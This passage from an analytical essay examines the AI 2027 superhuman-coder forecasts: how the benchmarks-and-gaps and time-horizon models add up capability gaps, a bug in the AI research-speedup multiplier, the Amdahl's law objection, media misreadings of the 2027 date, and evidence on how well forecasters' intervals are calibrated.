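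The correlation of 0.7 is harder to defend. Lifland and Jurkovic said only that the difficulties of the different capabilities were likely to be correlated, and there is no record of past gaps from which to estimate the number. The median isn't extremely sensitive to it. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 34 months, and 0.9 would give about 26. Replacing Lifland's intervals with FutureSearch's would change the median far more.

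### Overlapping gaps

AI companies work on several gaps at once, and one new model may handle larger codebases, need less feedback and cost less to run. The milestones allow for this because each one includes all the earlier requirements, so AI can't reach it before the earlier milestones. The size of a gap is the distance that remains when AI reaches the previous milestone. The forecast can correctly add these remainders together even if work on all the gaps starts on the first day. Adding the full distances would count the overlapping progress more than once.

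Lifland did try to estimate how much of a gap would remain after AI crossed the earlier ones. His median for the whole feedback-loop gap was about 27 months, which he cut to 6 to account for progress made while crossing the time-horizon and engineering gaps. His medians for those two gaps add up to 21 months, so the cut roughly amounts to assuming that feedback loops improve at full speed while AI crosses the first two gaps. Taking only the longest of Lifland's estimates instead of their sum, on the grounds that the gaps close in parallel, would therefore allow for the overlap twice.

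It's less clear that the simulation handles overlap well from run to run. If the time-horizon gap takes ten years to close, AI companies will also have had ten years to work on feedback loops, and they might already have closed that gap. But a lognormal can't be zero, and the positive correlation makes a long feedback-loops gap more likely in these runs. It makes sense to correlate the gaps positively because general difficulty would lengthen all of them, but overlap means a long early gap should also shorten the later ones. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled only the positive correlation, so their slowest runs are probably too slow.

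Lifland and Jurkovic also had to avoid counting the same progress in two gaps. METR's longer tasks tend to involve more code as well as more time, and they suspected that an AI able to do month-long METR tasks would already exceed their first milestone in other ways, particularly in coping with poor feedback. They shortened the doubling time to compensate. This change and an allowance for accelerating growth cut Lifland's median doubling time from 4.7 months to 3, which removes almost nine months over five doublings. He made the combined adjustment largely by intuition, and it is larger than any of his six later medians.

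Lifland and Jurkovic's other model, which extends METR's time-horizon trend, has no list of missing abilities. Lifland instead covered them by raising the required time horizon to 10 years, compared with about two weeks at the first milestone in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. He gave the benchmarks-and-gaps model significantly more weight because he thought it useful to model the gaps explicitly. Critics can also dispute the estimate for a particular gap, as FutureSearch did for feedback loops, which they couldn't do with a single figure of 10 years.

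### Gaps that aren't on the list

The seventh gap, "other", is an allowance for unknown problems. Lifland's median was 5.5 months, with an interval of 1 to 30 months, and he gave no reasoning. FutureSearch's median was 14.7 months, but its published explanation repeats the one for feedback loops word for word, which may be a copying error.

An early critic of the forecast doubted that any such list could be complete. The critic argued that people are poor judges of which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. As an example, the critic said the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas or paradigms.

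Lifland replied that a superhuman coder has little need for this ability. He also thought AIs already had some of it, and that it might not lag much behind their other skills. The first point is convincing, because the milestone covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. A lack of original ideas would slow AI research after the superhuman coder arrived more than it would delay the coder itself. On the general pattern, Lifland said it had usually been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding. He accepted that chess was a warning, since people had once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master it. RE-Bench is closer to an engineer's job than chess is, so the remaining gap is smaller, but that doesn't address the critic's point that people are bad at listing what the gap contains.

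A related reason to expect the estimates to be too short is that benchmarks tend to cover abilities that are easy to measure, and AI companies can improve quickly on whatever they can measure. A gap often remains because nobody knows how to test the missing ability. Benchmark trends may therefore overstate how fast AI will cross the gaps, and Lifland's estimates for engineering complexity and for cost and speed both rely on such trends. He acknowledged the problem in his notes on feedback loops, where he wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him and others, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. That was one reason he gave the feedback-loops interval a long upper end.

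Widening the seventh gap is the simplest way to allow for missing items, but a higher upper bound mostly lengthens the tail. Raising Lifland's upper bound from 30 months to 120 would have added only five and a half months to the sum of his six medians. To move the median forecast by years, a forecaster would have to believe that a large missing gap is probable, not just possible.

titotal's main objection to the gaps was that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so there is no good way to validate them. Lifland and Jurkovic had defined measurable milestones partly so that later evidence could prove them wrong, but they acknowledged that no benchmark existed that could show when an AI had passed one. They considered their data best for time horizon and for cost and speed. Even for cost and speed, where they had years of price data, it took them until December to notice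 that Lifland had calculated the wrong quantity.

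## April 2025: turning months of progress into calendar dates

The gaps add up to an amount of progress, measured in 2024-months. To turn that into a date, Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide how fast AI companies would make that progress. In their simulation, the pace can rise if each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, or if AI speeds up AI research.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

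The companion model, time-horizon extension, forecasts almost only growth in the time horizon. It calculates how long the horizon will take to grow from 15 minutes, the 80 percent time horizon that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the length a superhuman coder needs. Every run starts from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurement has error bars.

Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months. On METR's tasks, the doubling time was about 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but 3.5 months from 2024 onward. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding benchmark, it was 2.5 months. Their estimate is a compromise between the long trend, which rests on more data, and the recent one, which may better reflect how companies now train their models.

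The number of doublings depends only on the ratio of the two horizons. Lifland's median requirement of 10 years is 20,000 hours, at 2,000 hours to a work-year, so the number of doublings is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{20{,}000}{0.25} = 16.3.$$

If growth is exponential, every doubling takes the same time $T$, and the total is $nT$. If each doubling takes a fraction $a$ less time than the last, the total is a geometric series:

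$$T + T(1-a) + T(1-a)^2 + \dots = T\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}.$$

For superexponential growth, Lifland and Jurkovic set $a$ to 0.1. They also allowed for subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last. The same formula covers this case with $a = -0.1$. Each run picks one of the three curves at random. The table gives the results for a doubling time of 4.5 months, with Jurkovic's much lower requirement of about 250 hours for comparison.

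| Growth curve | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 percent | 50 percent | 73 | 45 |
| Superexponential | 45 percent | 40 percent | 37 | 29 |
| Subexponential | 10 percent | 10 percent | 168 | 71 |

Counting from April 2025 at the 2024 pace, 73 months of progress would end in May 2031 and 37 months in May 2028. The two curves are almost the same at first, since the second doubling takes 4.05 months on the superexponential curve instead of 4.5. By the seventeenth doubling, the superexponential curve takes 25 days.

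The total is proportional to the doubling time, whichever curve the program picks. In the exponential case, the total ranges from 41 months at 2.5 months per doubling to 147 months at 9, a difference of nearly nine years across the interval for this one input. Much of that range comes from the choice of data to extrapolate. METR's trend since 2019 would give 114 months, compared with 57 for its trend since 2024.

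The required horizon matters much less if growth is superexponential. Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one. Lifland's very wide interval for the requirement spans about five years on the exponential curve and 13 months on the superexponential one. The later doublings are so short that the total time can never exceed $T/a$, or 45 months, when the curve reaches infinity.

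This helps because the requirement is very hard to estimate. Lifland began with real work and thought an AI able to do six-month projects fairly consistently could probably automate large coding projects. He then raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks are easier than real work in some respects. For instance, they have clearer feedback, and the people METR timed weren't the best in their field and didn't know the code. On issues from METR's own repositories, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. Going from six months to 10 years adds a little over four doublings, which take 19 months under exponential growth or 5 months under superexponential growth. Jurkovic thought the weakness of METR's human comparison group justified a lower requirement. The group's own time horizon was only about 90 minutes, so he thought AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once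 it reached that horizon.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave the superexponential curve so much weight mainly because the recent trend was faster and because of an intuition that, for people at least, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Sampling the curve, the requirement and the doubling time from Lifland's distributions gives a median of roughly four and a half years at the 2024 pace, which is between the results for the two main curves.

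The model then adds about 4 months (80 percent interval 0.5 to 30) for the cost and speed gap. This is less than the 6.9 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model because AIs were already several times cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. Finally, the model subtracts about 1.2 months because METR tests models after their public release, and the company that builds a superhuman coder will have it before then.

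The benchmarks-and-gaps model uses the same three curves only for its time-horizon gap. At Lifland's medians, that gap takes 15 months on the exponential curve and 12 on the superexponential one. His other six gaps don't depend on the curve, so rejecting superexponential growth gives much less reason to reject this model's result.

### Speedups from AI research assistance

The estimates so far are in 2024-months, which take less calendar time if AI helps with the research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, defines the progress multiplier as how many times faster a company improves its algorithms when it uses AI in its research than it would if it couldn't use any AI newer than 2024. If the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks under that restriction, the multiplier is 5.

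Jurkovic guessed that AI was already making algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster, a multiplier of about 1.1. Lifland's median estimate of the multiplier when a superhuman coder arrives was 8.5, with an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's was 5.5, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 20. The multiplier for the same milestone is 5 in the takeoff forecast. Lifland's estimate may have been higher because he expected the first superhuman coder to be good at more than coding. He thought its judgement about which experiments to run would be at roughly the 80th percentile, with a 20 percent chance that it would already match the best human researcher.

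The multiplier applies only to algorithms. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of computing power and algorithmic efficiency add up, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that each supplied half of AI progress in 2024. AI research assistance doesn't make chip factories or data centres grow faster in the model, so compute keeps its 2024 pace of 1, and the overall speed is the average

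$$\text{speed} = \frac{v + 1}{2},$$

where $v$ is the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 8.5 therefore makes AI progress 4.75 times as fast overall.

The simulation moves forward one day at a time. On the first day the multiplier is 1.1, so one calendar day produces 1.05 days of progress. The program adds this to the total, calculates the share of the chain AI has crossed, and raises the multiplier slightly for the next day. It stops when the accumulated progress equals the length of the chain, and the number of days counted is the calendar time.

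The multiplier depends on the share of the chain crossed, so runs with long and short chains start and end with the same multipliers, and the speedups shorten every chain by the same proportion. The speedups also mean that the exponential curve isn't exponential in calendar time, as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Each doubling takes the same amount of progress but less time than the one before, because progress keeps getting faster.

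### A bug in the multiplier

Lifland and Jurkovic meant the help from AI to grow exponentially along the chain. A multiplier of 1 means no help, so the quantity that should grow is the excess over 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Their code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. If $f$ is the share of the chain crossed, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the first and last multipliers, the two versions are

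$$v_{\text{run}} = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{f}, \qquad v_{\text{intended}} = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_1 - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{f}.$$

The two formulas agree at both ends of the chain but differ in between. Halfway along, the code gave $1.1 \times \sqrt{7.73} = 3.06$, while the intended formula gives $1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{75} = 1.87$, so the code more than doubled AI's gain over the unaided pace of research. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the model's median about 9 months earlier. In June, titotal had run the faulty formula backwards and found that it implied AI research was slower than its unaided pace a few years ago.

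The table shows the size of the effect in a simplified chain. The chain's length is the sum of Lifland's seven medians, 42.5 2024-months, and the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5.

| Share of the chain crossed | Multiplier in the code | Calendar months so far | Intended multiplier | Calendar months so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 25 percent | 1.8 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 percent | 3.1 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 18.2 |
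| 75 percent | 5.1 | 19.4 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| 100 percent | 8.5 | 22.3 | 8.5 | 27.6 |

For a chain this simple, the day-by-day loop has an exact solution. Let $P$ be the length of the chain, and let $s_0 = 1.05$ and $s_1 = 4.75$ be the overall speeds at its start and end. Then

$$t_{\text{run}} = 2P\left(1 - \frac{\ln (s_1/s_0)}{\ln (m_1/m_0)}\right) = 85\left(1 - \frac{1.509}{2.045}\right) \approx 22 \text{ months},$$

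$$t_{\text{intended}} = P\left(1 - \frac{\ln (s_1/s_0)}{\ln \frac{m_1-1}{m_0-1}}\right) = 42.5\left(1 - \frac{1.509}{4.317}\right) \approx 28 \text{ months}.$$

The code therefore cut the chain by 48 percent instead of the 35 percent given by the intended formula, a difference of a little over 5 months in this example. The difference was larger in the full model, probably because many simulated chains are longer than this one and because more runs reach the slowdown that the model assumes from about 2029 when they finish later.

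The AI 2027 scenario is closer to the intended formula than to the version with the bug. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that AI in the scenario makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, a year before the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In a run that starts in April 2025 and finishes in March 2027, the intended multiplier reaches 1.5 around March 2026, while the bug moves that date to October 2025.

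With the intended formula, the first half of the chain takes 18 of the 28 months because the multiplier is still low. This limits the effect of the final multiplier. Lifland's interval for it runs from 2.5 to 40, but replacing 8.5 with 2.5 lengthens the simplified chain only to 34 months, and replacing it with 40 shortens the chain only to 21. Jurkovic's value of 5.5 gives 30 months.

The starting multiplier has a large effect on the forecast. The chain takes 31 months if AI made algorithmic progress 3 percent faster in 2025, and 24 months if it made progress 30 percent faster. Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess both this multiplier and the effect of a superhuman coder. A company could in principle measure the starting multiplier by having some of its researchers work without AI, but nobody can yet measure the effect of a superhuman coder.

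### How much the speedups move the forecast

titotal reports what happened to the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast when Lifland's simulation ran without any speedups. The median date moved four years later, while the most likely date stayed about where it was.

The four-year difference is much larger than in the simplified chain, which takes 42.5 months instead of 22 at a constant pace, a difference of less than two years. Much of the rest probably comes from the assumed slowdown. From 2029 the model halves the growth of compute, because companies may not be able to keep raising their spending so fast. Around the same time it halves the human contribution to algorithmic progress, because the number of researchers would grow more slowly. AI help offsets part of this second cut. The model takes the geometric mean of two paces, one in which AI multiplies what people do and one in which it adds to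 it. With no AI help, the pace of algorithmic progress falls from 1 to 0.5. With a multiplier of 3, it falls from 3 to 1.9.

Suppose the chain begins in January 2027, close to Lifland's median date for saturating RE-Bench. With the speedups in the original code, AI completes it in 22 months, just before the slowdown. Without them, AI has made 24 months of progress by January 2029, and the remaining 18.5 months of progress take 37 months at half pace. The total is 61 months, 39 more than with the speedups. Turning off the speedups moves the median into a period that the model already assumes will be slow, so the speedups would matter much less without the 2029 slowdown.

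The speedups hardly move the most likely date because the runs that produce it have short chains. Even before the slowdown is applied, a 48 percent saving brings the milestone forward by about 5 months on a 10-month chain and by four years on a 100-month chain. The speedups therefore shorten the right tail far more than they move the peak, so the peak alone understates their effect.

The four-year figure is approximate. Another reader who ran the code without speedups saw the median move by only a little over two years, possibly because the two readers switched the speedups off in different ways. Both also ran the code before the bug was discovered. Fixing the bug moves the forecast with speedups about 9 months later and doesn't change the forecast without them, so titotal's figure would fall to a little over three years. That is still a larger shift than most of the seven gaps could cause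 on their own.

The AI Futures Project later decided that its original speedups were too large. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December announcement of the replacement model, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. It attributes a significant part of that change to smaller speedups before AI automates all coding.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

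The main argument against large multipliers comes from computer engineering. According to Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a task takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. If coding takes half the time in AI research, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.98. Even infinitely fast coding would give no more than 2, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. A speedup of 5 would require coding to take 81 percent of research time, and Lifland's 8.5 would require 89 percent.

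In April 2025 the blogger Steve Newman made the objection at length in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He argued that AI research involves many activities besides running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that some will be much harder to automate than others. In the comments he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and of little help with the last 10, those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster. He was mainly criticizing the takeoff forecast's multipliers for later milestones, which range from 25 to 2,000, but he noted that in practice Amdahl's law often matters at speedups as small as 2.

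Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the argument. They replied that the time researchers now spend on each task doesn't set a limit on progress, because AI can also improve the quality of the work. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half running them, and AI speeds up only the choosing. If choosing became instant, the company would run twice as many experiments. If those experiments were also three times as informative, it would learn six times as much.

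That is a valid reply to a strict reading of Amdahl's law, but the example doesn't suit the superhuman coder, which doesn't have to be good at choosing experiments. Newman similarly wrote that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, likely to appear well after the ability to run them. He also doubted that progress is simply the product of how well a company does each activity, since doing better at one can't always make up for doing badly at another.

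A better defence is in Kokotajlo and Lifland's own derivation of the multiplier. They accepted that a 100-fold gain in coding would give a much smaller gain in research, and they estimated how far abundant coding could ease the remaining bottleneck, which is mostly compute for experiments. They considered five effects:

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
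| Researchers redesign projects to use smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fewer experiments fail because of bugs or run longer than necessary | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest effect comes from giving all of a company's chips to its best team. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a single team with all of them would leave many idle while it wrote the code for its next experiment. If writing code takes almost no time, the best team can use all the chips continuously. A team that used to have a fifth of them could then work about five times faster, although the company gains less than that because this delays its other projects.

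Multiplying the geometric means of the five ranges gives

$$2.12 \times 1.55 \times 1.55 \times 1.28 \times 0.89 = 5.8,$$

which matches their simulated median. They rounded it down to 5. So the forecast does allow for bottlenecks, and the disagreement is over whether these five guesses are too generous.

There is some evidence that they are. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for a superhuman AI researcher, the next milestone, they got a multiplier of 417. They thought this was far too high and used 25 instead, based mainly on surveys. They also cite interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who estimated how much faster AI would progress if each person had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged about 5, but their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to 14. People seem to overestimate when they break a speedup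 into factors, perhaps because the factors overlap. For example, a company that has already stopped wasting chips has less to gain from smaller experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the result of 417 was a reason to lower the multiplier for the coder too, but they thought their list also left out some benefits that would raise it.

A commenter on Newman's post argued that Amdahl's law was the wrong objection to the later milestones, because a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best people at the whole job, and 30 times faster, so no large part of the work remains at human speed. In the commenter's view, only a shortage of compute could then hold research back, and critics would have to show that better researchers couldn't get around it. One of the AI 2027 team agreed, but stressed how uncertain the estimates were. Newman accepted that his argument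 had depended mainly on misunderstanding the milestones. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he wrote that he still had trouble believing the very high speedups but that his intuition might be wrong.

His concession matters less for the date of the superhuman coder, because people may still be choosing the experiments at that milestone. The commenter granted that the objection does apply there. Compute is also a constraint, and the evidence on how tight it is consists of informal polls. In one, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60 percent of their current pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for leading AI companies, whose work uses more compute, and estimated 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. By that estimate, if everyone at a company worked 30 times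 faster with the same chips, research would go about 7 times as fast. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder is higher, which is a little odd because the coder has to speed up only part of the work, but the figure of 7 leaves out the coder's extra copies and higher level of skill.

The dispute changes the forecast date by months rather than years. If Amdahl's law limited the final multiplier to 2, the simplified chain would take 36 months with the intended formula, compared with 28 months at Lifland's 8.5 and 42.5 months with no speedup. The 2029 slowdown could add somewhat more delay to a run that finished eight months later.

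## April 2025: the published medians and 80 percent intervals

Lifland and Jurkovic published a forecast from each of their two models and a final, all-things-considered forecast. FutureSearch's forecasters did not forecast with the time-horizon model. The table gives each forecast's median year for the first superhuman coder, with the 80 percent interval in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
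|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the seven gap medians | 42.5 months | 32.6 months | 74.6 months |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to beyond 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to beyond 2050) |
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to beyond 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to beyond 2050) |

Reporting the medians as whole years omits some detail. Lifland later gave his two model medians as August 2027 and December 2028, which are 16 months apart. The second would have fallen in 2029 if it had been one month later.

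### One structure, three sets of judgements

The three benchmarks-and-gaps forecasts share a structure, so comparing them roughly tests how much the forecast date depends on who supplies the numbers. Their medians span five years.

FutureSearch used Lifland's interval for the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, so its later median comes mainly from longer gaps. Its gap medians add up to 32 more months of progress than Lifland's, and its forecast is more than three calendar years later. AI speedups should have made the calendar difference smaller than 32 months. It is larger probably because much of the extra progress falls after the assumed slowdown in 2029, and because AI speedups build up more slowly in a long chain.

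Lifland's and Jurkovic's forecasts differ mainly because of their starting dates. Jurkovic's interval for saturation is centred on about the start of 2026, a year before Lifland's. Starting Lifland's chain in January 2026, with his gaps unchanged, would give November 2027, close to Jurkovic's forecast. Jurkovic's gaps are ten months shorter in total, but he also expected a superhuman coder to speed up research less, with a multiplier of 5.5 instead of 8.5, so the difference in calendar time is smaller. In a simplified chain with the April code's formula, his gaps take 19 months and Lifland's take 22.

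FutureSearch's stated medians don't match its intervals, which complicates the comparison. Lifland and Jurkovic state that they modelled every gap except time horizon as a lognormal fitted to its 80 percent interval, which makes the median the geometric mean of the bounds. FutureSearch's stated medians, which combine the views of two forecasters, differ from these geometric means. For feedback loops, its interval is 1.7 to 58 months, with a geometric mean of 9.9, but its stated median is 18.3. Over the six gaps, the geometric means add up to 46 months and the stated medians to 62. If the program used only the intervals, it simulated shorter gaps than FutureSearch's forecasters intended, and 2032 is earlier than their medians imply.

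The three sets of judgements aren't independent either. Jurkovic adopted Lifland's reasoning for engineering complexity and largely agreed with it for cost and speed. All the forecasters worked from the same list of gaps, definition of a superhuman coder and starting benchmark. Forecasters who had drawn up their own lists would probably have disagreed by more than five years.

In the time-horizon model, both medians fall in 2027 even though Lifland requires a much longer horizon, but the upper ends of the intervals are six years apart. The longer horizon adds little time to superexponential runs but can add years to the slow runs that determine the 90th percentile.

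### Reading an interval from 2025 to beyond 2050

Lifland's 80 percent interval from the benchmarks-and-gaps model starts in December 2025, eight months after publication. The model therefore gave a 10 percent chance that a company would have a superhuman coder by then. No company did, but this is hardly evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90 percent chance.

The forecasts also assume no catastrophe such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a severe solar flare, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. An unconditional forecast has to include those possibilities. Suppose a forecaster accepts Lifland's median of December 2028 but sees a 20 percent chance that one of these events will stop progress for decades. The chance of a superhuman coder by December 2028 then falls from 50 percent to 40 percent. The 90th percentile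 moves past the end of those decades, because at most 80 percent of the probability is left for earlier dates.

It isn't entirely clear how far these conditions apply to the all-things-considered forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic state the conditions at the top of their document but also write that the final forecasts account for geopolitics and macroeconomics. The most natural reading is that these forecasts allow for a recession or a trade dispute but still exclude a war or a deliberate pause.

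The upper end of "beyond 2050" means only that at least 10 percent of the probability lies after 2050. It could be 11 percent or 25 percent. Lifland's all-things-considered interval originally ended at 2050, and four days after publication he or his co-authors changed it to "beyond 2050". They didn't explain the cutoff, but an exact year would have suggested more knowledge than they had, because the far tail depends mostly on the upper bounds they chose for a few gaps. In May, Lifland gave 2095 as the upper end for his revised model. Without an exact year, readers can't compare the widths of Lifland's and FutureSearch's intervals or tell how far an adjustment moved the upper end.

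The long tail also explains why the most likely year comes before the median. The most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive was 2027 in Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model and 2026 in his time-horizon model, but neither year was very likely. In the first model, the three years from December 2025 to December 2028 contain 40 percent of the probability, an average of 13 percent a year.

### Allowing for a wrong model

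A simulated interval reflects only the uncertainty that the forecaster put into the model. All of Lifland's runs assume that the gaps add up, that AI help grows with the share of the chain crossed, and that compute growth halves in 2029. An error in any of these assumptions would affect every run and would not show in the spread of the results. The bug in the speedup formula likewise affected every run, and it moved the median by about nine months.

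The all-things-considered forecasts are supposed to cover this risk. Lifland's median of 2030 was two or three years later than his models' medians. He later explained that he had given some weight to the possibility that the models rested on confused reasoning, used a poor framework or left out relevant factors. He also gave weight to other models and rules of thumb, most of which implied later dates.

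One way to make such an adjustment explicit is to mix two distributions:

$$\Pr(\text{arrival by } t) = w\,F_{\text{model}}(t) + (1-w)\,F_{\text{other}}(t).$$

Here $w$ is the forecaster's weight on the model, $F_{\text{model}}(t)$ is the model's probability of arrival by date $t$, and $F_{\text{other}}(t)$ is the probability if the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives a 60 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and the alternatives give 20 percent. With $w = 0.75$, the overall chance is $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, so 2030 is the median. Doubt about the model doesn't necessarily imply a later date. If Lifland had thought the alternatives equally likely to give earlier or later dates, his interval would have widened and his median would have stayed about the same.

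Jurkovic's adjustment was smaller. His final interval, 2026 to 2040, is five years narrower than the one from his benchmarks-and-gaps model, which is surprising because the final forecast should include more sources of uncertainty. It may be a compromise between his two models, whose intervals ended in 2033 and 2044. A weighted mixture of the two would end somewhere between those years, so 2040 seems to make little allowance for both models being wrong. FutureSearch moved both its median and the lower end of its interval one year later.

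The models also influenced the judgements that were supposed to correct them. Lifland says his median for AGI moved from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median in the opposite direction, from 2027 to 2028, and gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as his main reason. He added that the argument probably convinced him because other events had already shaped his intuitions, such as slower gains from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model). An all-things-considered forecast is therefore not an independent check on the model, although it can include evidence that the model leaves out.

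### The public reading of 2027

A scenario has to give its events specific dates, and many readers took the year in AI 2027's title as the authors' confident prediction. Lifland said on AXRP that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one can be more useful even if its exact sequence of events is unlikely. After Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the team considered setting the story about a year later. They decided that rewriting it would take a lot of time and change little of substance, so they recorded his later median in a footnote.

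That was evidently not prominent enough. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

The confusion grew when the group replaced its model in December and newspapers reported that it had postponed its predictions. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which identifies three kinds of error in the coverage:

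- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of a milestone in 2027.
- Several papers, including the Independent and the Washington Post, had compared the old most likely year with a new median or with the new model's result at median settings.
- Several had attributed the date on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's.

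Comparing an old mode with a new median makes a forecast appear to move even if the forecaster hasn't changed it. Kokotajlo's forecast did change, but by less than such a comparison suggests. His AGI median went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Counting from his earlier mode, the middle of 2027, adds a year. Lifland's median moved further, from 2031 to the start of 2035.

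A date calculated at median settings comes from a single run with every input at its median. The AI Futures Project notes that this date sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulated runs.

The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They wrote to the general contact address of each publication, but only one replied, and it denied that its article contained an error. Events did lag behind the scenario, though. By August 2026, the group estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

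### How often stated intervals contain the truth

80 percent intervals are well calibrated if about 80 percent of them contain the true value over many forecasts. The superhuman coder will arrive at most once, so its date can't show whether the April intervals were calibrated. The best available evidence is how often other intervals set by people with similar expertise have contained the true value.

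Software effort estimation is a close comparison, because developers are also guessing how long unfinished technical work will take. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken examined more than 100 industrial projects at six organisations, but only three projects had recorded the data needed to compare estimated ranges with actual effort. These three had minimum and maximum estimates for 49 activities. Project members regarded values outside the range as very unlikely, but the actual effort fell inside it for only 21, 33 and 44 percent of the activities in the three projects. In 13 student projects with 195 activities, explicit 90 percent intervals contained the actual effort 62 percent of the time on average.

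Wider ranges were no more likely than narrow ones to contain the true value. To cover 90 percent of outcomes, one of the industrial projects would have needed ranges more than eight times as wide as those it used.

In a second study, 20 professionals read the specification of a project that their company had already completed, which none of them knew. It had taken about 2,400 hours. Each gave a most likely figure and a 90 percent interval for the hours needed, and only two of the 20 intervals contained the actual figure. They then discussed the project in five teams, and two of the teams' intervals contained it. All the intervals concern the same project, so most of the misses could have occurred because it was unusually slow. But the project's leader reported no exceptional problems, and every individual's most likely figure was too low.

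The software developers broke the work down in the most detail, and their median estimate was 660 hours. The engagement managers, who handled contracts and customers, had a median of 1,550 hours and gave the only two individual intervals that contained the actual effort. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that a detailed breakdown can leave out activities that a comparison with whole past projects includes automatically. This is weak evidence, with only five people in each role, but it supports the worry that a list of AI capability gaps is incomplete.

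People may also pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. For *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen hired 62 experienced developers to estimate the effort needed to build a small system for recommending running shoes. He randomly assigned them to give either 80 percent or 98 percent intervals. Based on past estimation errors, the 98 percent intervals should have been about 2.5 times as wide. Their median width was 0.44 times the most likely effort, compared with 0.40 for the 80 percent intervals, a difference that could be due to chance. Jørgensen concluded that the developers were ignoring the confidence level, which is a separate problem from overconfidence. If he is right, we may learn little about a forecaster's range from knowing that they were asked for an 80 percent interval.

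Miscalibration of this size would matter a great deal in the AI forecast. If Lifland's interval of 1 to 48 months for cost and speed had only a 60 percent chance of containing the truth, its bounds would be the 20th and 80th percentiles. They would lie only 0.84 standard deviations from the centre, so $\sigma$ would rise from 1.51 to 2.30. The correct 80 percent interval would be about 0.4 to 132 months. The median would still be 6.9 months, but the mean would rise from 22 months to eight years.

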